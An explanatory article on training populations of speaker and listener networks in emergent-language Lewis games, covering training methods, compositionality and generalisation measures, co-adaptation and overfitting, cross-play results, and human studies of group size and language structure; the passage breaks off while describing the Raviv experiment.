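# Training Many Speakers and Listeners Instead of One Pair in Emergent-Language Experiments

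## How speaker–listener games are played, trained and measured

Emergent communication is the study of codes that artificial agents invent. In a typical experiment, one neural network, the speaker, sees an object and produces a short string of arbitrary symbols. Another network, the listener, reads the string and tries to work out what the speaker saw. Both start with random weights, so the first messages mean nothing, and a code forms only because training favours messages that lead to right answers. In the simplest design, one speaker and one listener train only with each other. Other experiments train a group of speakers and listeners who keep changing partners. The hope is that a code that has to work with many partners will be more regular and easier for outsiders to learn. Whether it is depends a good deal on how the experimenter pairs, trains and scores the agents.

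### The Lewis game

The game comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who used it in his 1969 book *Convention* to explain how signs can get their meanings by convention. *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) describes the game as having two agents. One can see the state of the world but cannot act on it, while the other can act but sees only the first agent's sign. Many papers call them the "sender" and "receiver". Both agents gain when the act suits the state. Lewis's example was Paul Revere's lantern code, in which one lantern in the church tower meant the British were coming by land and two meant they were coming by sea. The opposite code would have worked just as well, but once the man in the tower and Revere had settled on one, neither could do better by changing his own habit alone.

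Useless arrangements can also be stable. If the speaker always sends the same sign, the listener does best to ignore it, and the speaker then has no reason to vary it. Lewis assumed rational players who knew each other's interests. Brian Skyrms later showed that natural selection could produce the same kind of signalling, and noted that reinforcement learning, in which an agent keeps behaviour that has been rewarded, works similarly. This made it possible for neural networks to play the game. A brief literature search for *ELCC* (2024), a collection of emergent-language corpora, found 43 papers that use minor variations of the game.

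The game has two common forms. In the reconstruction game, the listener receives only the message and must rebuild the object. In *On the Role of Population Heterogeneity in Emergent Communication* (Rita, Strub and colleagues, 2022), for example, objects have four attributes with four possible values each, and the listener must name the value of every attribute. In the discrimination game, the listener also sees a set of candidates and must pick the speaker's object from among the distractors. *Emergent Communication at Scale* (Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues, 2022) uses photographs and up to 1,024 candidates. The number of candidates affects what an accuracy score means, since a listener who guesses is right one time in five with five candidates and about one time in a thousand with 1,024.

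Discrimination and reconstruction games reward slightly different codes, although Rita and colleagues call the two forms "inherently similar". Suppose a speaker has only two messages for four objects: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. It could group the objects by colour, or it could group the red circle with the blue square and the red square with the blue circle. In a discrimination game with randomly drawn distractors, both groupings work equally well, because each leaves the listener in doubt equally often. In a reconstruction game, grouping by colour is better, because the listener at least gets the colour right. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. When the reconstruction loss measures the distance between guess and original, objects that share a message in any optimal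 code are, on average, more alike than a random pair. In a discrimination game, even a random assignment of messages can be optimal. The proof assumes a listener that can learn any mapping, which real networks only approximate.

### One training step

Suppose the speaker network sees a red circle. It computes a probability for every symbol in its vocabulary, draws one, takes that symbol as input for the next draw, and continues until the message is complete. The product of the drawn symbols' probabilities is π(m | x), the chance of sending message m for object x. The listener reads m and assigns a probability ρ(x | m) to each possible object. The training program then shows the listener the right answer and gives the speaker a reward.

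The listener is trained by supervised learning. Its loss is −log ρ(x | m), where x is now the true object, and gradient descent adjusts its weights so that it assigns that object a higher probability the next time it receives the same message.

The speaker cannot learn this way. A small change in its weights alters the probabilities of the symbols, but the symbol it actually drew stays the same, so the listener's error has no smooth path back through the message. Most experiments use a policy-gradient method called REINFORCE instead, which makes a message more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. With a baseline b, usually an estimate of the typical reward, the speaker's loss is

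−(R − b) · log π(m | x).

The reward R may be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as in the game of Chaabouni and colleagues, or it may be the log-probability that the listener gave to the true object. As an example of the second case, suppose the speaker says "aa" for the red circle and the listener gives the red circle a probability of 0.25, so R is about −1.39. If the average reward in the batch is −1.80, R is 0.41 above average, and the update makes the speaker more likely to say "aa" for a red circle. A below-average reward would make it less likely. Experimenters usually add an entropy bonus, which rewards varied symbol choices, so that the speaker does not settle on the first message that works. At test time the speaker stops sampling and picks the most probable symbol at each position.

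The listener therefore learns what the right answer was, while the speaker learns only how well its message worked. In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, however, Li and Bowling (2019) train the listener by REINFORCE as well, so it too learns only from success and failure.

### From one pair to a population

Two networks that train only with each other can drift into conventions that work between them and nowhere else, a process known as co-adaptation. Population training changes the partners. The procedure for N speakers and N listeners, close to the one Rita and colleagues use, is short:

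```
create N speakers and N listeners with random weights
repeat until the losses stop changing:
    draw one speaker S at random
    draw one listener L at random
    draw a batch of objects
    S sends one message per object; L answers each message
    update S by policy gradient on the rewards
    update L by gradient descent on its errors
```

When each step pairs one of N speakers with one of N listeners, N = 1 is the single-pair game. With a larger N, each agent plays in only one step out of N on average, so agents in a large population would get much less practice over the same number of steps. Chaabouni and colleagues avoid this by drawing N pairs at every step, so each agent gets one update per step on average, regardless of population size. Fitzgerald (2019), in *To Populate Is To Regulate*, keeps pairs together for longer. Each agent has four training partners in all, and a pair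 plays 1,024,000 steps before its members return to the pool.

Papers define population size differently, so comparing their figures takes some care. Rita and colleagues count pairs, so their N = 10 means twenty networks. Fitzgerald counts networks, so a population of ten is five speakers and five listeners. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, also count agents, but each agent both speaks and listens.

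Rita and colleagues spell out four assumptions of this procedure that usually go unstated. The program draws all agents equally often. Every speaker can meet every listener. Agents do not know who their partner is. All speakers have the same architecture and learn in the same way, as do all listeners, so agents in the same role differ only in their random starting weights and in chance events during training. None of these assumptions holds in human communities. Anonymity affects the code particularly directly, because a listener cannot interpret a message differently depending on who sent it. If two speakers use the same message for different objects, the listener can only guess the more likely object.

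Toquebiau and colleagues object to the fixed roles. In the standard procedure, a speaker never hears another speaker and receives only rewards from listeners, so speakers can influence each other only indirectly. People, by contrast, pick up expressions from others and reuse them. In the alternative design, two agents meet and one speaks. The other then learns to interpret the message and also, with a smaller weight, to produce the same message in the same situation. Both agents update after every exchange, whereas most other work averages over a batch. Experiments with fixed roles therefore use "community" in a weaker sense than linguistics does, and a failure to find an effect of community size in them may not carry over to agents who copy each other.

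In *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023) contrast two training schemes. In what they call "Standard training", each listener learns from every speaker it meets. In partitioned training, each listener learns only from its own speaker, while the speakers still collect rewards from many listeners.

Population training for language has little to do with Population Based Training, a well-known method for tuning hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which ordinary training leaves fixed). *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced a version in which many copies of a model work on the same task in parallel with different settings. From time to time, a weak copy takes over the weights and settings of a stronger one and then varies the settings slightly. At the end, the experimenter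 keeps the best model. In population training for language, the agents exchange messages instead of copying weights.

### Scoring the code

Accuracy in the game is the most obvious measure, and it leaves a lot open. It is a score for a speaker and a listener together, so a poor result may be the fault of either. In a population the usual practice is to average over all possible pairings, or over a sample of them. Michel and colleagues also report accuracy separately for pairs that never trained together. Above all, very different codes can reach the same accuracy, as three codes for the four objects show:

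| Object | Compositional code | Holistic code | Code with new letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | aa | aa | cc |
| red square | ab | bb | cd |
| blue circle | ba | ab | dc |
| blue square | bb | ba | dd |

Each code gives every object a different message, so a listener who has learned either one wins every game on these objects. In the compositional code, the first letter gives the colour and the second gives the shape, so the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts. In the holistic code, individual letters have no meaning, and the listener has to memorise each message whole. *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) counts the possible codes for a toy world of this size. There are 256 ways to assign the four two-letter messages to four objects. Only 24 of them give each object a different message, and of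 these 8 are compositional and 16 are holistic. If accuracy were the only pressure, and a pair landed on one of the 24 at random, it would get a holistic code two times out of three. With more attributes and values, the chance of landing on a compositional code is far lower.

**Generalisation** is accuracy on objects that the agents did not see in training. Rita and colleagues set aside a fifth of their 256 objects and count a success only when the listener gets every attribute right. Suppose the blue square is missing from training. With the compositional code, the three other messages are enough to work out that its message should be "bb". The holistic code has no such rule, though in this tiny world one could still find the message by elimination. Elimination does not work in real experiments, which have far more possible messages than objects (often 20 symbols and up to ten positions,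 or about ten trillion strings). Test objects of this kind are new combinations of familiar values, so a high score does not show how the agents would handle a colour they had never seen. A low score does not identify the cause of the failure. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, distinguish a speaker whose messages become ambiguous on new objects from a pair whose agreement does not extend beyond the training set.

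**Topographic similarity** is the usual stand-in for compositionality. Henry Brighton and Simon Kirby proposed it in 2006, and Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, applied it to neural agents. The idea is that similar objects should have similar messages. One takes every pair of objects, measures how far apart the objects are and how far apart their messages are, and computes the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. For objects, the distance can be the number of attributes that differ. For messages it is normally the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. Four objects make six pairs:

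| Pair | Attributes that differ | Edit distance, compositional | Edit distance, holistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For the compositional code, the two lists are identical and the correlation is 1. For the holistic code, the correlation is −0.5, because the two pairs of objects with nothing in common have messages that differ by a single letter. All 16 holistic codes in this world give −0.5. Ren and colleagues report 0.5 for theirs. Correlating the full four-by-four distance tables, which include each object's zero distance from itself, gives that figure.

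A high topographic similarity score is good evidence of a regular code, but a low score is weak evidence against one. Suppose "a" always means red, "b" blue, "c" circle and "d" square, but the colour comes first for red objects and the shape first for blue ones, giving "ac", "ad", "cb" and "db". Every letter keeps its meaning, yet the score falls from 1 to 0.5 because edit distance counts a change of order as a change of content. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) makes the same point about free word order, synonyms and homonyms, which are all common in human languages. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) adds that the measure fails to account for less trivial forms of composition, including some found in natural language. Ben Zion and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to expect objects with similar messages to be similar, but that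 similar objects can have different messages, since several quite distinct captions can fit one picture. The measure penalises both kinds of mismatch alike. It also needs a sensible distance between objects, which is easy to define for lists of attributes but much harder for photographs, where Chaabouni and colleagues found topographic similarity a poor guide to generalisation.

**Language similarity**, which Rita and colleagues call synchronisation, compares speakers with each other. It is 1 minus the average edit distance between two speakers' messages for the same object, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged over all objects and pairs of speakers. The three codes show that it is not a reliable measure of mutual understanding. A speaker of the compositional code and a speaker of the holistic code have a similarity of 0.5, the value expected by chance with two letters. A listener who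 hears both without knowing which one is talking can be sure only of "aa". The other three messages each have two possible meanings, so the listener's accuracy cannot exceed 62.5%. If a speaker who uses the new letters replaces the holistic speaker, the similarity drops to 0, but the listener can reach 100% because no message stands for two objects. Michel and colleagues point out that success across a whole population does not require a common language, since the listeners may have learned several.

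Toquebiau and colleagues, whose agents send a single symbol, measure "conventionality" as the probability that two agents use the same symbol in the same scene. This is stricter than edit distance, which takes partial overlap into account. Rita and colleagues also report the entropy of each speaker's messages, which is low when a speaker always uses the same message for an object and high when it alternates between synonyms. Low entropy does not mean that the speakers share a language, because each can consistently use a different one.

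**Ease of teaching** measures how readily new listeners learn a trained speaker's code. Li and Bowling freeze the speaker, make it use its most probable message for each object, and train 30 new listeners for 1,000 iterations each. One code is easier to teach than another if the listeners' learning curves reach higher success with less training. This comes closer than the other measures to testing whether a third agent could join the conversation. However, the new listeners usually have the same architecture as the original ones, so the curves show what is easy for that kind of network, not necessarily for a different network or a person. The results also depend on the task, so Chaabouni and colleagues give new listeners a different task from the original game, such as classifying or reconstructing the image, to test whether the messages carry useful information beyond what that game required.

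## What goes wrong with a single fixed pair

Co-adaptation, the drift towards habits that work with only one partner, occurs in many kinds of multi-agent learning, including games in which the agents send no messages. It affects Lewis games more than most, because the code is itself a habit that the agents learn together. A less obvious problem with a single pair is that the listener can fit the training objects so closely that there is little pressure left on the speaker to make its code regular.

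### Swapping partners between pairs

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured the general problem with a game of laser tag. Two agents move around a grid map, and each sees only the area near it. An agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with its beam, which sends the other back to a starting place. Both agents are trained by reinforcement learning, and each treats the other as part of its environment.

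The researchers ran the same training several times and changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the chance events. Every run produced one player 1 and one player 2. Each player 1 then played 100 episodes with the player 2 from each of the runs. The average scores fill a square table called a joint policy correlation matrix, with a row for each player 1 and a column for each player 2. Players who trained together meet on the diagonal, and players who had never met fill the other cells. If D is the mean of the diagonal and O is the mean of everything else, the proportional loss is

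R = (D − O) / D.

On one small map, D was 30.44 and O was 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. The score adds up both players' points, so the drop does not come from one player beating an unfamiliar opponent. Nor does it come from different training methods, since all the runs used the same one. On two larger maps, where the agents see a smaller share of what is going on, Lanctot and colleagues report losses of 62.5% and 71.7%. (The averages they print for the first of these maps, 23.06 and 9.06, work out at 61%.)

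Swapping partners caused almost no loss in two other games on similar grids. The score fell from 147.34 to 146.89 when the agents only collected apples, and by 2.2% when they only had to reach their destinations. This is probably because these games need little coordination, and a swap does more harm the more an agent's best behaviour depends on what its partner does.

In a Lewis game, an agent's success depends completely on its partner. The four objects and four two-letter messages from the earlier example allow 24 unambiguous codes. If two pairs each settle on one of these codes at random, play perfectly, and then exchange listeners, each listener will on average get one object in four right, which is no better than guessing. By the formula above, the loss is 75%.

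The same kind of matrix is now the standard test in zero-shot coordination, the study of agents that must cooperate with partners they have never met. Researchers in that field call the diagonal mean "self-play" and the off-diagonal mean "cross-play". Runs that differ only in their seed may be too alike to stand in for real strangers, whose programmers would have made different choices. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* They wrote 22 versions of one algorithm, trained eight agents with each, and discarded the 11 versions that played poorly. In the cooperative game Yokai, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 with each other, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. Varying only the seed therefore seems a fair test, at least for this game and this algorithm, which was designed to avoid arbitrary conventions. Wolski and colleagues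 also warn that the cells of a matrix are not independent, because one badly trained agent lowers the scores in a whole row and column.

Agents that learn only by playing with their training partner still do much worse with strangers. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game. On one kitchen layout, ordinary self-play agents score 172 with their own partner and 36 with a partner from another run. On four of the six layouts, their average score with strangers is below zero. Large language models that write the agent's behaviour as a program nearly close this gap. On the first layout, programs by GPT-6 Astra score 198 with their own partner and 191 with one from a separate session, although the model tested its drafts only against themselves. But such a model starts with extensive knowledge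 and instructions to work well with strangers, while networks in emergent-language experiments start with random weights and a reward for understanding one partner.

### The best possible listener

A pair can also fail without any change of partner when it has to talk about objects it did not see in training. Rita and colleagues analysed this failure in their 2022 paper on overfitting in Lewis games, which is separate from their study of population heterogeneity. They first consider how well any listener could do with a given speaker.

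Let p(x) be the frequency of object x, and π(m | x) the probability that the speaker sends message m for it. A listener who knew both could use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each object is after a given message:

ρ*(x | m) = p(x) π(m | x) / Σ p(x′) π(m | x′).

The numerator is how often the speaker sees x and sends m. The denominator sums this quantity over all objects, which gives how often the speaker sends m at all. No listener can do better than ρ*, because the listener's loss is the average of −log ρ(x | m), and by Gibbs' inequality this average is lowest when the listener's probabilities equal the true ones.

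Suppose the four objects are equally common. The speaker always says "aa" for the red circle. For the red square, it says "ab" two times out of three and "aa" one time out of three. Each blue object has its own message. Of all messages, a quarter are "aa" for the red circle and a twelfth are "aa" for the red square. An optimal listener that receives "aa" therefore gives the red circle a probability of 3/4 and the red square 1/4. Every other message identifies its object with certainty.

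The optimal listener belongs to one particular speaker, and it changes whenever the speaker does. (With several speakers it has to interpret a mixture of their codes, which becomes important in larger populations.)

### Splitting the loss in two

A real listener ρ falls short of ρ*. For any object and message, its loss is the optimal listener's loss plus a remainder:

−log ρ(x | m) = −log ρ*(x | m) + log [ρ*(x | m) / ρ(x | m)].

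Averaging both sides over objects and messages gives the decomposition that Rita and colleagues prove:

loss = H(X | M) + E[ KL( ρ*(· | m) ‖ ρ(· | m) ) ].

H(X | M), the information loss, is the conditional entropy of the object given the message. It measures how uncertain even the best possible listener remains about the object. It is zero when each message stands for only one object, and highest when messages are unrelated to objects. The other term, the co-adaptation loss, is zero when the real listener interprets every message as the best possible listener would. In this term, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and E is the average over the speaker's messages.

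In the example, suppose the real listener treats "aa" as equally likely to mean either red object and makes no other mistakes. Its total loss, using natural logarithms, is 0.231. Of this, 0.187 is information loss, which no listener can avoid because the speaker uses "aa" ambiguously. The remaining 0.044 is co-adaptation loss, which occurs because this listener has not learned that "aa" usually means the circle.

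The information term of the loss depends only on the objects and the speaker, so the listener receives a gradient only from the co-adaptation term. The speaker receives gradients from both terms. It can reduce the loss by making its messages less ambiguous and also by moving its code towards what this particular listener already interprets correctly. In training, the speaker receives a single reward that does not separate the two terms.

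If the listener were always optimal, only the information term would remain. The speaker would then only need to be unambiguous, so a holistic code would work as well as a compositional one. Any pressure towards an easy-to-learn code has to come through the co-adaptation term, and that pressure weakens as the listener approaches its optimum.

Rita and colleagues extend the proof to discrimination games, where the optimal listener also takes the candidates into account, and to rewards based on accuracy. But the agents must share an objective. If the speaker's reward is accuracy while the listener minimises its log loss, as in many experiments, the two objectives may have different optimal listeners, and the speaker's loss gains a third term for the gap between them.

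### Which part overfits

All of this applies separately to the training objects and to the full set of objects, so there are two ways to overfit. The speaker's messages may be unambiguous for the training objects but ambiguous for others, or the listener may interpret messages correctly only for the objects the pair trained on. To find out which happens, Rita and colleagues used a world large enough to make generalisation difficult. Objects have six attributes with ten values each, which makes a million objects. The agents train on 4,000 of them (0.4%), with another 1,000 each for validation and testing. Messages have up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of ten, so there are enough messages for every object to have its own. The researchers ran each experiment with six seeds, and the pairs generally reconstructed more than 99% of the training objects correctly.

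Calculating the optimal listener exactly would mean summing over all the objects, so the researchers trained a substitute. They froze the speaker and the listener, then trained a new "probe" listener, starting from random weights, on the speaker's messages until it stopped improving. The probe's loss is an estimate of the information loss, and the real listener's loss minus the probe's is an estimate of the co-adaptation loss. For the test estimate, they trained the probe on objects from the whole world, because a probe trained only on the 1,000 test objects could memorise them and make the speaker look clearer than it is. The method takes a lot of compute, since every measurement requires training another network, and an imperfect probe will overstate the information loss somewhat.

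In ordinary training, the information loss soon fell to nearly zero on both training and test objects, so the speaker was giving distinct messages even to objects it had never seen. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on the training objects but rose without levelling off on the test objects. The failure was therefore in the agreement between the two agents, because the messages for new objects contained the necessary information but the listener could not extract it.

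It would be easy to conclude that co-adaptation is simply harmful and that the speaker would be better off without it. Rita and colleagues tested this by giving the speaker the loss

(1 − α) · information loss + α · co-adaptation loss.

Setting α to 0.5 gives the two terms equal weight, as in ordinary training. At 0, the speaker is trained only to make its messages unambiguous, while the listener still learns to interpret them. Generalisation was about 15 points higher at 0.5 than at 0, so adapting to a listener that is still learning improves the code, even when the adaptation overfits.

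The researchers could not usefully go above 0.5, because their reweighting method then gives the probe's reward a negative weight. The method is no longer guaranteed to work as intended, and in practice training soon became unstable. They suggest that this happens because a new listener spreads its guesses almost evenly over all objects, so a speaker trained too strongly to match it can do so most easily by sending meaningless messages.

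### Holding the listener back

If co-adaptation improves the code but overfitting it does harm, then preventing the listener from overfitting should give a better code. After each speaker update, Rita and colleagues reset the listener to new random weights and trained it for a fixed number of steps before updating the speaker again. With fewer than 50 steps, the pair did badly on both training and test objects. Between 50 and 250 steps, it did well on both. Above 250, it was perfect on the training objects, but its test accuracy collapsed. The usual listener, which trains alongside the speaker without being reset, gave results close to those of the listeners that overfit most.

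In another version, the listener also restarted after each speaker update but trained only until its performance on the validation objects stopped improving. This early stopping is a standard guard against overfitting. The resulting listener approximates the optimal listener for the whole world better than one trained to the end, which becomes optimal for its 4,000 training objects.

Restarting the listener thousands of times is costly, so the researchers also tried ordinary regularisation methods, which discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely, on a listener that trained continuously. Weight decay penalises large weights. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. They also removed layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. The results were:

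| Listener | Generalisation | Topographic similarity | Co-adaptation loss on test objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous training | 0.58 | 0.22 | 4.64 |
| Continuous, with dropout | 0.64 | 0.24 | 4.86 |
| Continuous, without layer normalisation | 0.70 | 0.24 | 4.68 |
| Continuous, with weight decay | 0.72 | 0.25 | 4.29 |
| Continuous, with weight decay and without layer normalisation | 0.87 | 0.30 | 2.12 |
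| Restarted, with early stopping | 0.95 | 0.39 | 1.10 |
| Restarted, with the best fixed number of steps | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.97 |

Generalisation here is the share of attributes that a listener gets right on test objects, so guessing would give 0.10. This measure is more lenient than the all-or-nothing score in the study of population heterogeneity. The test uses a new listener, trained on the speaker's messages for the training objects and stopped early, so overfitting in the pair's own listener cannot lower the score directly. The low score of 0.58 therefore means that the speaker's code had itself become harder to extend to new objects, because the speaker was trained on rewards from an overfitted listener.

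The effect probably arises because a listener's training affects which messages earn the speaker more reward. A listener that has memorised every training message interprets irregular messages as well as regular ones, so the speaker gains nothing by being regular. A listener with less training can rely only on patterns that many messages share, such as a letter that usually means red. It interprets messages that follow these patterns more accurately, so the speaker earns more reward for sending them.

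The table supports this account best at its extremes. Dropout, weight decay and the removal of layer normalisation each raised generalisation by 6 to 14 points on their own, but the co-adaptation loss on test objects changed little relative to its variation across runs (4.64, with a spread of 1.22). The loss clearly fell only when the researchers combined two of the methods or restarted the listener. The smaller gains may come from something that this loss does not capture. The benefit of removing layer normalisation is also odd, because *Language Evolution with Deep Learning*, a handbook chapter for linguists by Rita, Michel and colleagues (2024), lists normalisation among the methods that prevent overfitting. The researchers also tuned the regularised runs for the best generalisation and accepted settings under which as many as a quarter of the runs failed to converge.

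Regularising the speaker did very little. With weight decay on the speaker alone, generalisation rose from 0.58 to 0.62 and topographic similarity stayed at 0.22. When the listener already had weight decay and no layer normalisation, adding weight decay to the speaker slightly reduced generalisation, from 0.87 to 0.82. The overfitting is mainly in the listener, which fits with the listener being the agent that learns from the right answers.

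Topographic similarity rose and fell with generalisation as the number of listener steps changed. Some earlier experiments had found no relation between the two. Rita and colleagues suggest that this is because those experiments all used continuous listeners, whose scores fall within such a narrow range that a correlation would be hard to see. Even the best codes, however, scored only 0.42 on topographic similarity. They were far easier to extend to new objects than the usual codes, but they were not close to the tidy two-letter code of the earlier example.

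### The same test with photographs

Rita and colleagues repeated the comparison in a discrimination game with 1,000 candidate images. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. A separate network had already turned each image into a list of numbers, so the agents did not have to learn to see. The researchers trained pairs on the full training sets and on about a twentieth and a hundredth of them. Generalisation was:

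| Training images | CelebA, continuous | CelebA, early stopping | ImageNet, continuous | ImageNet, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| One twentieth | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| One hundredth | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

The less data the pair had, the more early stopping helped. With 2,123 portraits, a hundredth of CelebA, the score rose from 0.39 to 0.69. Weight decay on a continuous listener achieved much of the gain with far less computation, reaching 0.60 on the smallest CelebA set and 0.62 on the smallest ImageNet set. With all the images, an ordinary pair already generalised well and had little room to improve. An experiment that adds more agents to a game with plentiful data may find no benefit because there is little overfitting to reduce.

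As in the image games of Chaabouni and colleagues, topographic similarity did not track generalisation. On the smallest CelebA set, it was 0.32 for the continuous listener and 0.30 for early stopping. Using labelled attributes instead to measure the distance between portraits made no difference. Either the codes that generalised better were no more compositional, or the measure cannot detect their structure in photographs.

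### Changing partners as a regulariser

None of these gains needed a population, since there was only one speaker and one listener at any time. Restarting the listener does give the speaker a new partner after every update, much as in experiments that replace listeners periodically, but the runs with weight decay kept the same listener throughout and still reached 0.87. Poor generalisation in a single pair therefore does not prove that a language needs a population.

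Before this analysis, Fitzgerald conjectured in 2019 that a single pair may capture "non-general and highly particular representations", and that learning within a population has an implicit regularising effect. A variety of partners would then serve the same purpose as weight decay or early stopping in a single pair. Fitzgerald's small test gave mixed support. Image encoders from populations gave new pairs a better start than encoders from single pairs, but populations of six networks did clearly better than populations of ten.

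Earlier laser tag experiments gave some evidence that training against varied behaviours helps. Lanctot and colleagues trained agents in a series of levels, beginning with one that acts at random. At each level, an agent learned to play against a weighted mixture of the other player's behaviours from that level and those below. With ten levels, the loss from swapping partners on the small map fell from 34.2% to 5.5%. The agents' score with their own partners dropped from 30.44 to 28.20, while their score with strangers rose from 20.03 to 26.63. Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. On the largest map, the loss fell from 71.7% to 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten. The researchers call the effect "opponent/teammate regularization" and suggest trying it next in emergent-language games.

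Training with varied partners does not always help, though. In the Overcooked comparison by Chirra and colleagues, Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with a population of partners, scored only 22 with its own partner and 1 with strangers on the layout where plain self-play scored 172 and 36. The researchers point out that training with a population takes a lot of computation, and that nobody knows how to build one that covers the partners an agent will meet.

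The split of the loss gives reasons for and against the conjecture in Lewis games. A listener with several speakers has more messages to memorise, which may slow its overfitting, and a speaker with several listeners gains less from the quirks of any one of them. But ten speakers still describe the same 4,000 objects, and a large enough network that trains for long enough can memorise all ten codes. The usual population procedure also doesn't stop training the listener when it begins to overfit.

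Early results with symbolic messages went against the conjecture. The 2024 chapter by Rita and colleagues reviews four studies and concludes that "Population size does not behave as a regularization factor". In *Drawing with Strangers*, however, Kim (2026) found that population size had a strong effect when agents communicated by drawing a few straight strokes. The listener must choose among ten images, which do not include the speaker's own. The correct choice is another image of the same class, such as a different handwritten 7. Each agent both draws and interprets, and training stops when a group reaches a fixed accuracy among its own members, so larger groups do not score better just because they have practised more.

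With handwritten digits, that fixed accuracy was 0.95. Lone agents, whose drawing and interpreting networks trained only with each other, scored 0.229 with partners from independently trained groups, where guessing would score 0.1. Agents from groups of 256 scored 0.898. By the formula of Lanctot and colleagues, the proportion of accuracy lost with unfamiliar partners fell from about 76% to about 5%. With small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, accuracy with unfamiliar partners rose from 0.157 for lone agents to 0.460 for agents from groups of 64, compared with 0.60 within the group. Larger networks gave no comparable improvement. Training many speakers with one listener, or one speaker with many listeners, helped much less than training many of both.

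Kim attributes the effect to the drawings' resemblance to the images. As groups grew, their drawings came closer to reference sketches that a program had made purely to look like the images, and agents whose drawings were closer to the references did better with strangers. The drawings still looked highly abstract to humans. Letters don't provide this resemblance, because "a" looks no more like red than like blue. Even if two communities each invented a perfectly compositional code for the four coloured shapes, a listener from one paired with a speaker from the other would be right only one time in four on average.

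## Group size and language structure among people

Several linguists have argued that languages tend to become more regular as more people use them. An experiment with invented languages found this effect in groups of only four and eight people. If the same holds for neural networks, a larger population should produce a more compositional code. However, the evidence from real languages is much less settled than the experimental result, and differences between people and networks may explain why a result from one does not carry over to the other.

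### Regular partners and strangers

People who often talk to each other develop private shortcuts. In 1996, the psychologists Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark described one kind, the conceptual pact. When two partners settle on a name for an object, they also agree, for the time being, on how to think of it. In one of their tasks, people who had to pick out one shoe among several might call it "the pennyloafer". They often kept that name when there were no other shoes and "the shoe" would have been enough, but they dropped it more readily with a new partner. Psychologists still debate how far such pacts depend on the particular partner.

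Wray and Grace (2007), in *The consequences of talking to strangers*, apply a similar idea to whole communities. They distinguish esoteric communication, among people who share a culture and a way of life, from exoteric communication, with strangers. People who know each other can leave out what everyone already knows, and can use idioms and irregular forms that would baffle an outsider. Few adults join such a community, so nearly everyone learns the language in infancy, and small children pick up irregular forms without analysing them. A stranger has to rely mostly on the message itself, so the speaker has to build it from parts the stranger can interpret. Native speakers may also simplify their speech for adults who are learning the language. Wray and Grace therefore expect frequent talk with strangers to make a language more regular and its meanings more transparent.

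On this account, size matters mainly because people in a large community meet more strangers. Wray and Grace warn that no single social fact determines what a language is like, and most of today's big languages are used both with strangers and with people the speaker knows well. An English speaker can write instructions for anyone to follow and also send a spouse a message that nobody else would understand.

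Other explanations do not involve strangers. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Communication Systems in Different Sized Populations* (2013) describes a drawing game in which members of an eight-person group at first drew quite different signs for "museum", including two people looking at an exhibit and a building with a dinosaur inside. The researchers propose that a larger group produces more variants for its members to choose from, and that they keep the ones that are easier to learn.

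### Invented languages in groups of four and eight

In *Larger communities create more systematic languages*, Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019) tested whether group size by itself affects language structure. Their main data come from 144 native Dutch speakers, in 12 groups of four and 12 groups of eight. The researchers report separately on six more groups of four, not counted in the 144, that played a shorter version of the game.

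Each group spent about five hours inventing a language for 23 scenes, using only 15 letters and a hyphen. Each scene showed one of four unfamiliar shapes moving away from the centre of the screen in some direction. The shape also had a fill pattern unique to that scene, so people could either describe the shape and direction or give each scene an arbitrary name.

The members first made up names for eight scenes. They then communicated in pairs, changing partners every round. One partner typed a label and the other picked the scene from a set of eight, and they alternated roles. The researchers added three scenes per round until there were 23, so for several rounds the groups kept meeting scenes that had no name yet. Everyone had the same amount of practice, 14 rounds of 23 turns, but people in groups of eight met each partner only twice, while those in groups of four met each partner at least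 four times.

Raviv and colleagues scored the structure of each participant's language with a version of topographic similarity that uses a Pearson correlation instead of a rank correlation. The distance between two scenes was the difference between their angles as a fraction of 180 degrees, plus 1 if their shapes differed.

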